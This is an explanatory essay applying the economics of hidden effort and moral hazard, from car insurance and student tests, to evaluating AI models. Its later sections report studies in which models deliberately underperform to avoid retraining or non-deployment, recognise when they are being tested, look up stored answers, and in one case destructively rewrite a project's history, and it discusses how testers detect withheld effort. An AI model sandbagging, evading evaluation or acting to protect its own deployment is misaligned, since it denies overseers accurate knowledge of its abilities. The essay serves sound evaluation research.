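where g is a constant and θ₁ and θ₂ vary between drivers. Anyone can avoid accidents by leaving the car parked, so the model has no separate limit on ability. A good driver is someone for whom a low risk costs little.

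If we ignore risk aversion and later years, a driver reduces λ until reducing it further would cost her more than she would save by having fewer accidents. The table shows two invented drivers.

| | θ₁ | θ₂ | Accidents a year if each costs her €1,000 | Accidents a year if each costs her €1,210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First driver | 400 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Second driver | 720 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

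Two agents that differ in how strongly they respond to incentives can have the same accident rate until accidents become more expensive, so a researcher needs at least two levels of incentive to tell them apart.

The Portuguese data, from 2004 to 2010, contain two sources of price variation. Drivers move between 18 risk classes with different premiums, and sales agents gave some customers discounts of up to 25% that looked close to random. Using either source alone led to the same estimates, which is reassuring because each could be biased in a different way. Unlike the surprise rate cuts in South Africa, the discounts were part of the sales offer, so they may have affected who signed up.

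Jeziorski and colleagues find that hidden differences in how burdensome it is for drivers to be careful matter about three times as much for accident risk as differences in how much drivers dislike risk. In their simulations, a driver's risk class after 40 years explains less than 5% of the variation in these traits, because accidents are mostly luck. Decades of experience rating can therefore give drivers a reason to be careful without revealing much about these traits.

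The cost formula implies that every driver with any accident risk changes that risk at least slightly when her incentives change. The model can therefore produce a very small response but never exactly zero, so the evidence that Portuguese drivers respond at all has to come from comparing drivers with different discounts, or the same driver in different risk classes.

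## What ability, effort and incentive mean for an AI model

The drivers, borrowers and typists in the economists' studies had abilities, could slack off and cared about money. Ability, effort and incentive have less obvious meanings for a language model, and a design borrowed from insurance can mislead if it applies these terms loosely.

### Two parts of a model's type

A model's hidden type includes its preferences as well as its capability. Preferences here are stable patterns in what the model chooses when it has several options, whether or not the model has feelings. For example, a model has a preference if it reliably gives short answers or reliably protects some goal of its own.

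Effort is how much of its capability the model applies to the task in a particular episode. It is an action, so it can change from one prompt to the next, while both parts of the type stay fixed as long as the weights do. Goal-directedness is researchers' term for the share of its relevant capability that a model applies to the goal it has been given. When a model holds back to protect a goal of its own, its low effort is an action that results from its preferences.

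Sandbagging therefore involves both hidden effort and hidden type, which makes the economic labels harder to apply. Rauba and colleagues call it moral hazard when a model secretly works against its user after release, and adverse selection when a model hides its aims in order to be released. But the second case also involves a hidden action, because concealing its aims is something the model does. A tester who catches a model hiding its aims learns about both its effort on the test and the preferences behind that effort.

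### Four reasons for a low score

A model may be unable to do the task, in which case more work often brings no more success. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes puzzles that several older models failed to solve even when they used large numbers of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Qwen3 235B solved 21% of the puzzles of normal difficulty for humans and none of the hard ones. DeepSeek V3.2 solved about half of the normal puzzles, but its accuracy collapsed on the hard ones even though it wrote more.

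The tester may also have prompted the model badly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or ordinary use. Questions that worked well for one model could leave another doing little better than guessing. A tester who put the same questions to every model would have underrated some of them.

A model may also save effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K3's developer penalised it during training for exceeding a token budget, and that Inkling's developer penalised it for each token. Such training can teach a model to stop early. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often left out parts of a request under standard settings, but wrote longer and more detailed answers when the prompt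 asked for detail. Some apparent laziness is ordinary error. If errors are independent, a model that follows any single instruction 90% of the time will follow all five instructions in a request only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time.

Lastly, a model may withhold effort to serve another aim, as in sandbagging. For example, a model might read that its developer will restrict it if it scores high in chemistry, and then get chemistry questions wrong that it answers correctly elsewhere.

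The four reasons differ in what should raise the score.

| Reason for the low score | More tokens | A better prompt | A reward the model values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable | No | No | No |
| Badly prompted | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Economising | Yes | Yes, if it asks for thorough work | Yes |
| Withholding | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Only if it outweighs the other aim |

If offering a reward improves a model's performance, the model was not trying fully before. It may have been economising on effort, or withholding ability to serve some other aim. To tell which, a tester can look at where the model falls short. An economising model should cut corners wherever work is long or tedious, while a withholding model should fall short where the result matters to its other aim, even on questions that take almost no work.

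### What a token count measures

A model's work is easier to count than a driver's care, because its reasoning tokens and tool calls leave a record. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, relate accuracy to tokens with the curve

q = M(1 − e^(−kx))

Here q is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly, x is the number of tokens it uses, M is the ceiling that accuracy approaches as x grows, and k is how quickly accuracy approaches M. Real models need some tokens before they can answer anything, so the fitted curve subtracts a start-up amount from x.

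On a set of competition maths problems, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters has an estimated ceiling of 50%, and one with 3 billion has an estimated ceiling of 82%. With the right token budgets, the two models can get the same score.

| Model | Tokens needed to score 48% | Score with twice as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | About 740 | 50% |
| Llama 3B | About 360 | 76% |

This is the problem of the two agents who both scored 0.6, with tokens in place of effort. A tester who can raise the token budget until accuracy stops improving can estimate each model's maximum accuracy.

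But the ceiling, M, equals capability only if the prompt suits the model and the model spends its tokens working towards the right answer. Even a very capable model would have a low fitted M if it spent thousands of tokens working out a plausible wrong answer. The tester would count those tokens as high effort, though the model had applied little of its capability to the task.

Token counts are also a poor way to compare models, since a model can use more tokens because it is weaker. In *OckBench* (2025), Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% right, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B averaged 26,200 and got 67.5% right.

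*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) proposes measuring effort from inside the model. A model processes each token through a series of layers, and the measure is the share of tokens for which its prediction is still changing in the deep layers. This may distinguish hard thinking from padding. It wouldn't show the purpose of the thinking, since inventing a convincing mistake can also take hard thinking.

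Sreenivas and Larson's data also could not have shown extra work lowering a model's score, because of how they fitted their curves. They let each model answer every question under a generous token limit. For each x, they then counted the questions it had answered correctly in x tokens or fewer, and this count cannot fall as x increases.

### When a higher effort setting loses tasks

Many developers let users choose how much reasoning a model does, on a scale that may run from "none" to "max". In a study published in October 2026, Sun and colleagues tested eight models at different settings on four benchmarks. More effort usually improved scores, sometimes by a large margin. GPT-5.6-terra answered 7% of competition maths questions correctly with reasoning switched off and 97% at the "xhigh" setting.

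There were exceptions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 tasks at "high" but only 73 at "xhigh". At "xhigh" it solved five tasks that it had failed at "high", but failed eight that it had solved.

This is weak evidence that the extra effort did harm, because the model tried each task only once at each setting. If chance alone decided which setting won each of those 13 tasks, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur more than half the time. Sun and colleagues also found such reversals on another benchmark with four runs per task, but at rates comparable to chance. They therefore don't claim that the higher setting makes any particular task harder.

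The researchers have better evidence that effort changes how a model works. In SWE-Bench Pro, an agent repairs real software, and the project's stored history can contain the official repair. GPT-5.6-sol read that repair in 16% of tasks at "low" effort and 75% at "xhigh", and its success rate rose from 61% to 77%. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model solved 59% at both settings. With only 44 tasks, they could have missed a moderate benefit from effort, but much of the original gain probably came from looking up answers.

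Extra work can also do direct damage. In one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 at its highest setting rewrote a project's history and removed a record that the task required it to preserve. Its run at a lower setting passed.

Even the amount of work doesn't always rise with the effort setting. GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls per task with reasoning switched off and 5.4 at "low", on a set of tasks it could solve at every setting. The total cost was more than four times as high with reasoning off, even though the model did less reasoning at each step.

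The user chooses these settings, so the study shows what models achieve when someone else raises their effort, but not how much effort they would choose under different incentives.

### What has to hold before incentives reveal effort

A tester who wants to find withheld effort by changing a model's incentives relies on five premises.

For an incentive to work, it must affect something that the model's choices depend on, and the model must believe it. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that a promise in a prompt is not an incentive unless it enters into the agent's decision. In 240 runs with two models on 60 tasks for personal assistants, incentive wording had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). The models may already have been trying fully, or the wording may have been irrelevant to their choices, and an experiment of this size could also have missed a modest effect.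 Su did raise success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100% by changing the resources allocated to each task. But in Su's framework, resources can include stronger models and longer thinking, so this is better evidence that the agents lacked resources than that they lacked motivation. As for belief, borrowers who doubted the South African lender's promise of cheap future loans would have had little reason to repay in order to get them, and a model has even less evidence that a tester keeps promises.

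The incentive must also leave the rest of the task unchanged. A lender can change the interest rate without changing the other terms of the loan, but a tester usually has to describe the stakes in the prompt, and that description becomes part of the task. If she writes that a hospital will rely on the answers, the model may become more cautious, check different things or suspect a test. The UK's AI Security Institute acknowledges this last problem in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do, so a model could reasonably suspect that such a task is a test.

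Capability has to stay fixed. This is easier to ensure than it was for Safelite's installers, who may have learned to work faster, because a model's weights don't change between runs unless someone changes them. But an "AI agent" is often a system that can choose between several models. The agent studied by Sreenivas and Larson receives a share α of the value of its results and pays c for each token, so it maximises

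αq − cx

As the agent's share rises, it spends more tokens and eventually switches to a better model. The researchers calculate that it should switch at a share of about 0.37 when choosing between the two Llama models, if the larger one costs four times as much per token. A learning program they trained on the task switched at 0.41. By their fitted curves, the switch raises accuracy from about 47% to 70% and reduces the number of tokens from about 690 to 590. A tester who thought this was a single model would wrongly conclude that it had been holding back a great deal. She needs to keep the model, its tools and its memory the same when she varies the stakes.

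Greater effort must not lower the score. Results from Sun and colleagues suggest that this usually holds on average across many tasks, but not for every task or setting. If extra checking fixes some answers and spoils others, the score may not change even though the model is trying harder. A tester can check for this beforehand by raising the effort setting and seeing whether the score rises. She should also remove any answers the model could look up, or she may mistake a change in strategy for hidden ability.

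The remaining premise is that the model can't tell test episodes from real ones. Li and colleagues gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This shows that models can often recognise a test when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or act on it. The scores also depend on honest answers, since a model could hide its awareness by sandbagging this test too.

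*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) names the quantity that matters more, the difference between a model's behaviour in tests it recognises and in conditions like those of real use. The evidence on its size is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which inserting or deleting a model's remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which such edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

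A developer can compare how often its model makes such remarks in tests and in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this and finds similar rates, except on a test of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. But as the report acknowledges, a model that makes no such remark may still know it is being tested. A model that recognises every episode as a test can also hold back equally at low and high stakes, and then comparing its performance at the two won't reveal that it is holding back.

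### What is easier than with people, and what is missing

An insurer never learns how the buyers of full cover would have driven with minimum cover. A tester can observe the equivalent for a model almost directly, by running identical copies from the same starting point under different terms. The copies have no memory of other runs unless the tester provides it, so a surprise can work every time, which it could not with the South African lender's clients.

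Randomisation is also cheap. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 65% one takes roughly 1,500 runs under each condition. In the study by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol's software repairs cost about $0.27 to $1.24 each on the tasks it solved at every setting. At those prices, 3,000 runs would cost about $800 to $3,700.

But 3,000 runs of one model are 3,000 observations of a single agent, not a sample of different agents like Shearer's nine tree planters. We can learn a lot about that model from these runs, but not how the next model will behave.

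A tester can also record every command an agent runs and, for some models, all of its written reasoning. Insurers have no comparable record of their drivers. These records make an agent's effort less hidden, but they don't fully reveal it. Rauba and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, and the computation inside the model is much harder to read.

Pay is the most obvious incentive missing for an AI model. A model has no living expenses and normally no bank account, so a cash bonus may be worth nothing to it. Researchers have tried promised rewards, and penalties for high scores, to find an incentive that works in place of pay.

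Models also don't decide whether to take part. Sreenivas and Larson calculate the smallest share of the value that their agent needs to break even, below which it would rather not work. This makes sense if the agent is a business that pays for tokens, but the model that the business uses doesn't pay for them and can't leave for a better offer.

As with Shearer's planters, this keeps selection out of the comparison, but the tester also loses a source of information. Herbst learned a lot about his typists from the hourly wages they turned down. A tester could let a model choose between two sets of terms, but the choice would reveal little unless the model cared about the difference.

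### Is a model an economic agent?

Rauba and colleagues think that economics applies whenever an agent has information that is hard to check and goals that conflict with those of the person or system it works for. They argue that both conditions can hold for language models. An agent may have read documents that its supervisor has not, and in experiments, models have shown goals that nobody deliberately gave them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield made a related argument earlier in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, based on the economics of contracts that can't cover every situation.

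One objection is that economic models assume rational agents, and people often aren't rational. Rauba and colleagues reply that the assumption fits AI better than it fits people, because developers train models to optimise an objective. But although training on an objective shapes a model's behaviour, the resulting model may not pursue that objective, or any other, consistently. Rauba and colleagues concede that it is unclear what counts as a contract with a model, and suggest treating its public release as the moment of signing.

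Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, is more sceptical. Incentives work on people by appealing to their self-interest, and Kolt sees only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents have any. Developers could try to build in self-interest, but an agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user. Kolt also argues that incentives often target the wrong problem, because agents that fail "lack competence, not motivation". In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* (2020), Carlier and Davidson also doubt how well economists' models apply to AI, because the models rarely feature an agent more intelligent than the person it works for, and their conclusions can change when the assumptions change slightly.

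Kolt's point about self-interest is a good reason to doubt that paying a model will make it behave. It is a weaker objection to using incentives as a test, since a test needs only some condition that changes the model's effort, whether or not the model is self-interested. The extra line that made Claude Fable 5.2 cheat less offered no payment. The argument about competence was probably right about most failures in early 2025, and may still be. But a tester can't assume that incompetence explains a particular low score, because she is trying to find out whether the model lacked competence or motivation.

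## Offering people and models a reward for trying harder

The most obvious way to change an agent's effort is to offer it a reward for a better result. Economists have tried this with school students taking tests that don't count towards anything.

### A payment announced too late to study for

In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) gave high school students in the United States and Shanghai 25 mathematics questions to answer in 25 minutes. The questions came from past rounds of PISA, an international test that governments use to compare school systems. In the 2012 round, Shanghai ranked first in mathematics and the United States 36th.

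Just before the test, the researchers gave some students an envelope with $25 in one-dollar bills, or the equivalent in Chinese currency. The money was theirs, but they would lose a dollar for each question they got wrong or left blank. Other students, chosen at random, took the same test with no money at stake. None of the students knew in advance what they would be doing or that they could be paid for it. The reward could therefore raise scores only by making students try harder, whereas a reward announced a month earlier might also have led them to study.

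The trial's registry entry, Gneezy (2018), gives the final sample as 447 students at two American schools and 656 at four schools in Shanghai. Without payment, the Americans averaged 10.2 correct answers and the Shanghai students 20.5. In their working paper, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) estimate that payment raised American scores by 1.4 to 1.6 questions, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. In Shanghai the gain was about a quarter of a question, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers repeated the Shanghai experiment in 2018 with more students, and the published paper still reports no substantial improvement there.

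The American students scored higher when paid because they attempted more questions and got a larger share of them right. Unpaid students left more and more blanks as the test went on, and payment raised the share of questions attempted in the second half by about 10 percentage points. Guessing could explain that increase, since a wrong answer was penalized no more than a blank. But the share of attempted questions that students got right also rose by about 4 points, and guessing would have lowered it.

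Only the paid students were told in their instructions that a blank counted as a wrong answer, so the offer gave them a useful hint as well as an incentive. The hint could explain some of the extra answers, but not the second result, that more of them were correct.

Payment didn't raise everyone's score. Gneezy and colleagues used earlier exam results and personal details to predict each American student's score. Students with a predicted score below about 11 attempted more questions when paid, but their scores hardly rose, presumably because they didn't know the material. An evaluator who looked only at scores would have concluded that money had no effect on these students' effort.

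The researchers read the Shanghai result as a sign that students there were already working at or near their limit. The scores alone can't establish this, because the students might have cared less about the money. But unpaid Shanghai students also kept answering questions until the end, so there was no visible lapse in effort for payment to correct. They also had room to score higher, since the largest gain in the first round of the experiment was at the best Shanghai school.

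Gneezy and colleagues calculate that the American gains would lift the United States from 36th to about 19th if they carried over to the real PISA. That is a large extrapolation from two schools, though some of Shearer's tree planters also changed rank once their pay depended on output.

### A reward that was too small or too late

A reward can also fail to raise scores when students do have effort to spare. In *The Behavioralist Goes to School*, Levitt, List and colleagues (2016) studied more than 5,700 students in and around Chicago who took short computer tests with no consequences for them. They again announced the rewards just before the test. Large rewards handed over immediately afterwards raised scores by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but small payments and large rewards promised for a month later had no effect.

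If these students had been offered only the delayed reward, they would have seemed to be doing their best, much as the South African borrowers would have if offered only the immediate discount. Levitt and colleagues varied the size of the payment partly for this reason. Students who are already trying their hardest, or who don't know how to score higher, won't respond to any amount, but students who find the effort unpleasant may ignore a small reward and respond to a large one.

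Teachers also told the researchers that the tests took much longer than usual when there was a reward. The researchers had no timing data to confirm this.

### Promising money to a language model

In late 2023 a social media post suggested that chatbots give better answers if the user promises a tip. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested this on 11 sets of questions. ChatGPT got 78.0% right when the prompt said there would be no tip, and between 78.1% and 78.3% when the prompt promised from $1 to $1,000. The smallest Llama 2 model improved from 42% with no mention of a tip to 53% with a promised $10, but it also gained almost 8 points when the researchers rephrased the question as a command. Adding a single space to the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers. Because the models were so sensitive to wording, a gain after a promised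 tip was weak evidence that the model had responded to the money.

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with better controls. They gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and copying out distorted text. In one prompt they promised $0.50 for each correct answer, and in an otherwise identical prompt they said there would be no payment. In a second pair of prompts, they also told the model that it was a human taking part in an experiment. Each model did each task 20 times under each prompt.

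| Average accuracy | No payment | $0.50 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Prompt calling the model a human participant | 68.6% | 68.6% |

With a neutral prompt that mentioned neither money nor humans, the average was 68.5%. (Several of the p-values in the paper are above 1, which is impossible, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them.)

Each of these averages rests on 3,680 answers, so the standard error of the difference between two of them is at most about 1.1 points. That makes an average gain of more than about 3 points unlikely. The results are much less precise for any one model, which gave only 160 answers per prompt. A model could have gained 5 points from the promise of money without the gain being clearly distinguishable from chance.

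Belotti and colleagues conclude that models can't adjust their effort, because each query triggers a fixed computation whatever the prompt says about pay. On this view, a model always works as hard as its architecture allows. This conclusion goes well beyond their evidence. The amount of computation per token may be roughly fixed, but a reasoning model can write more or fewer tokens, and Sun and colleagues found that models often score much higher at settings that make them reason more. Comparing token counts with and without the promised payment would test the claim more directly than comparing accuracy.

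The design also left models little scope to respond. The researchers had already set the reasoning budget to "high" for models where it was adjustable. They counted an answer as wrong if it took more than 2,048 tokens, including the reasoning, or more than two minutes. Under the neutral prompt, the models always got the additions right and averaged at least 90% on three other tasks, so they had almost no room to improve on those. Longer reasoning might have helped on a hard task such as sudoku, where they averaged 25%, but it could also have exceeded the limit.

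### Prompts that discourage

There is more direct evidence that a sentence in the prompt can change how much effort a model puts into a task, though mostly by reducing it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put ten messages in front of 1,305 small tasks and gave them to five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Eight messages were meant to motivate the model, for example by promising $1,000, threatening a punishment or offering encouragement. The other two were meant to discourage it, and one of them said that the task was probably too difficult and that there was no point in trying hard. GPT-4o then graded the answers from 1 to 7 on seven scales, including apparent effort.

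Both discouraging messages made all five models write shorter answers that scored lower for effort and overall performance. Some models put in more visible effort after some of the motivating messages, but the quality of their answers improved less, and no message helped every model on every measure. For four of the five models, the threat of losing money worked better than the promise of gaining it.

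These results are evidence against the idea that models can't adjust their effort. A sentence with no information about how to do the task made the models perform worse than they had just shown they could. They may have been obeying, since telling a model that there's no point in trying hard is close to telling it not to. But even then, they would have done worse because they reduced their effort, not because they lacked ability.

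It is less clear why effort fell more easily than it rose. The models may already have been trying nearly as hard as they could, or the experiment's limit of 1,000 tokens per answer may have kept them from writing more. The grades are also a rough measure of effort, because a judge that sees only the answer may mistake length for effort, and GPT-4o graded its own answers along with the other models' answers.

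The reward did affect which tasks models chose in a separate experiment by Nahum and colleagues. When one of two tasks came with the $1,000 reward, the models picked it 81% of the time on average, from 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 95% for Mistral 7B. This doesn't mean they wanted the money, since a model trained on human writing might pick the paid task because people usually do. The choice also required no effort, because the researchers stopped the model before it began the work.

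The models also rated how motivated they felt by each task, and these ratings correlated with performance at between 0.33 and 0.41. This is weak evidence about effort. The models gave low ratings to tasks they can't complete, such as counting to a billion, so differences in ability could produce the same correlation.

### A game with the payoff built in

A promised dollar is not part of the task, and a model can do the task well while ignoring the dollar. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) instead made the payoff part of the task, as points in a game.

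Two agents must each choose from a list of options with known values. One option on each list is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. Before choosing, an agent can either answer an easy question for 0.35 points or give up k points to look up the unsafe option on its partner's list and post a warning. Looking it up is effort in the economist's sense, because the agent gives up points and its partner gets most of the benefit.

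To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script. If the model looks up the hazard, the team always succeeds, and if it answers the easy question, the team always fails. Success is worth 0.5 points per agent, or 1 point in total, and the model receives a share, α, of that total. It also gets 0.15 points for its own final choice in either case. Its payoffs are therefore

looking up the hazard: 0.15 + α × (2 × 0.5) − k

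answering the easy question: 0.15 + 0.35

The two are equal when

α = 0.35 + k

With a 0.10-point penalty for looking up the hazard, a model that maximizes only its own points should switch to looking it up when its share passes 0.45.

| Model's share | Points for looking up the hazard | Points for the easy question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

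Looking up the hazard is worthwhile for the two agents together in all three rows, since it earns the team 1 point and uses up only 0.45. But in the first row, the model's share is too small to make the lookup worthwhile for the model itself.

Malenfant tested five models with nine costs, from 0 to 0.40, and a range of shares, which gave 3,015 decisions per model. The table shows how often each model looked up the hazard.

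| Model | Share 0.05 below the switching point | At the switching point | Share 0.05 above it | All cases where looking up paid less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 67% | 79% | 99% | 70% |
| Fable 5 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

For the first three models, Malenfant estimated the share at which the model would look up the hazard half the time. On average, the estimate differed from the prediction by 0.013 for Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron and 0.030 for Opus.

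These distances don't really rank the models by how closely they followed their incentives. The shares around the switching point were 0.05 apart, and Malenfant drew a straight line between neighbouring ones to find where a model crossed 50%. Sol and Nemotron both behaved as the theory predicts on either side of the switching point, except in one of Nemotron's 405 decisions just above it. Their distances differ because, when both actions paid the same, Sol usually looked up the hazard and Nemotron usually didn't.

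The game is good evidence that some models can adjust their behaviour closely to a payoff, but weaker evidence that a reward would make them work harder on an exam. The prompt included an instruction to pursue their private payoff, so Sol and Nemotron may just have been following it. And although looking up a hazard meant giving up points, it took the model no more work than answering the easy question.

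### Understanding the payoff without following it

Fable 5 looked up the hazard in 98% of the cases where this left it with fewer points, even though it could work out which action earned more. Malenfant tested this ability with 1,005 separate questions per model about the payoffs. Fable, Muse, Opus and Sol answered all of them correctly, and Nemotron got 99.7% right.

The prompt also asked each model for a short reason for its move. Fable typically wrote that the easy question had a slightly higher payoff, but that it would not trade its partner's safety for a small private gain. As Malenfant notes, such statements don't establish what caused the choice, but they fit both the moves and the answers about payoffs.

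A check like this works when the tester can measure the relevant ability separately, in a setting where the agent has no reason to hide it. Here the only ability needed was simple arithmetic, so a quiz could rule out inability. In a chemistry test, a model might understand the reward and still be unable to answer the questions. A wrong answer on the quiz would also be harder to interpret than a right one, because a model might fail on purpose.

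More strangely, Opus 4.8 looked up the hazard 15% of the time when doing so lowered its score by 0.05 points, but 59% of the time when the penalty was larger. Its stated reasons suggest that it mostly followed the payoffs when little was at stake and put safety first more often when the conflict between payoffs and safety was larger. A tester who assumed that a stronger incentive always has a stronger effect would misread this model.

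A tester also can't assume that a model will respond the same way in different settings. In the scripted game, raising the cost from 0 to 0.40 lowered the rate at which Fable looked up hazards by only 1.8 percentage points, which could be chance. In the full game, without a scripted partner, the same change lowered the rate from 56% to zero, possibly because the scripted game had made it clear that Fable's partner would come to harm without its help. Someone who had run only the scripted game might have concluded that costs don't affect Fable's behavior.

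### Reading a rise, and reading no change

If offering a reward raises an agent's score, and the offer didn't help in any other way, then the agent had capability it wasn't using. Matched prompts like those Belotti and colleagues used are a good precaution, because they differ only in whether they promise money. It also helps to look at how the agent got the higher score.

Another of Malenfant's experiments shows why. An automatic method rewrote the prompts for the full game to raise the score, and the success rate of teams running on Muse Spark rose from 22% to 100%. The new prompts relied on a pattern in this version of the game, where the highest-value option was always the unsafe one, rather than on more effort from the model. It looked up the hazard only 0.3% of the time, down from 51%. When Malenfant removed the pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-value option became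 the unsafe one, it fell to zero.

How much a tester can learn from a score that doesn't change depends on how likely the reward was to work on a model that was holding back. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is withholding effort, and that the promise of money would raise the scores of one in ten such models. If the score doesn't rise, the chance that the model is withholding effort is still

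(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 4.5%

If the reward would have worked on nine in ten, the chance would fall to about 0.5%. She sees the same unchanged score in both cases. None of the experiments with promised money included a model that the researchers knew was holding back, so they provide little evidence about which figure is more accurate.

The tester can narrow down the explanations by collecting other evidence.

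| Why the score might not change | What would help to check |
|---|---|
| The agent is already trying fully | Signs of full effort without the reward, such as work that doesn't tail off |
| It tries harder but lacks the ability | More attempts or more reasoning, with no more correct answers |
| The reward is too small or too late | A larger or more immediate reward |
| The test leaves no room to respond | Harder questions and higher limits on time and tokens |
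| It doesn't believe the offer | Rewards that it can see the tester deliver during the session |
| It doesn't care about the reward | Whether the same reward changes a choice that costs it something |

With models, the hardest conditions to meet are that the model believes the offer and cares about the reward. A tester can make an offer more believable by keeping some promises early in the session. If the model doesn't care about the reward, a larger amount won't help, and the tester has to find something else that affects its choices. For a model like Fable 5, someone else's safety may work better than points or money. But a prompt that mentions someone's safety may change the task as well as the incentive.

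## Making a high score costly to the model

A promised reward reveals withheld effort only if the model wants the reward. A tester can also turn the incentive round. She keeps the questions fixed and, in one condition, tells the model that doing well will bring something it may want to avoid, such as retraining or the loss of a capability. In the other condition, a high score costs nothing. The measure is

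accuracy gap = accuracy when a high score costs nothing − accuracy when a high score is costly

Suppose a model gets 90% of chemistry questions right in an ordinary test, but only 60% after reading that a score above 70% will lead to retraining. Lack of knowledge can't explain the 30-point gap, because the model gave the right answers when there was no penalty for a high score. A penalty only has to lower the model's effort, whereas a reward has to raise it above its usual level, which is impossible if the model is already trying its hardest. The models that Nahum and colleagues tested also lowered their effort more readily than they raised it.

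As with rewards, a gap of zero is harder to interpret, because the model may not care about the consequence of a high score, may not believe it will happen, or may be holding back in both conditions.

### Told to fail, or told what success would cost

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, describe two experiments from 2024 that differ in how much the prompt asked of the model. In the first, van der Weij and colleagues instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might give away dangerous information. It got more of these questions wrong than it did under a control prompt, so it could lower its score selectively when asked. Summerfield and colleagues object that the model may just have been following instructions, as models tend to do. They are right that the result doesn't establish a motive, so the experiment is best read as showing an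 ability.

In the second experiment, the testing organisation Apollo Research gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it in the prompt that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the questions right. Nobody told it to answer wrongly, but it scored lower than it did without this information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The model had inferred that failing would serve the goal, but the goal came from the prompt, so the model may have been doing what it thought its instructions required.

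### A test with no goal in the prompt

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 joint study by OpenAI and Apollo, includes a test that gives the model no stated goal or role. The model answers questions and learns that a high score will lead its developers to remove capabilities and not deploy it.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI report that the company's o3 model sandbagged in 1.7% of samples late in its capabilities training, before any safety training. The released version did so in 10.8%. Between the two versions, the share of samples in which the model reasoned about how someone would grade or oversee it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

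Over the same period, however, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in another test, which tempts models to falsify records. The OpenAI researchers think the consequences of a high score at least partly motivated the sandbagging, and they note that it persisted across many variations of the test.

They also ran the test in reverse, telling the model that a score below the threshold would block its deployment. During capabilities training, the model reasoned more and more about being evaluated, but only in the version that penalized a high score. Both versions mention a test and a threshold, so those words alone can't explain the increase. However, comparing the model's scores across the two versions would give more direct evidence of withheld effort than comparing its reasoning.

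Sandbagging at these rates is easy to miss in a short test. Suppose a model that normally gets 90% of questions right starts deliberately missing some. A tester needs about 170 questions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10.8-point drop in accuracy, and more than 5,000 to have the same chance of detecting a 1.7-point drop.

### Results for newer models

Later models have also sandbagged without being told to fail. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Apollo's summary page, *Scheming research*, reports that a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sandbagged in September 2025 and showed strong evaluation awareness. In March 2026, Apollo described GPT-5.4's sandbagging rate as low and comparable to those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2.

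Low rates of misbehaviour are less reassuring when models often recognise tests. A model that works out what a sandbagging test measures has a reason to answer honestly in that test and hold back in others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Apollo's tests of the model for deception and sabotage. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the "xhigh" effort setting and 50.6% at "max". Apollo, which had only three days for the work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

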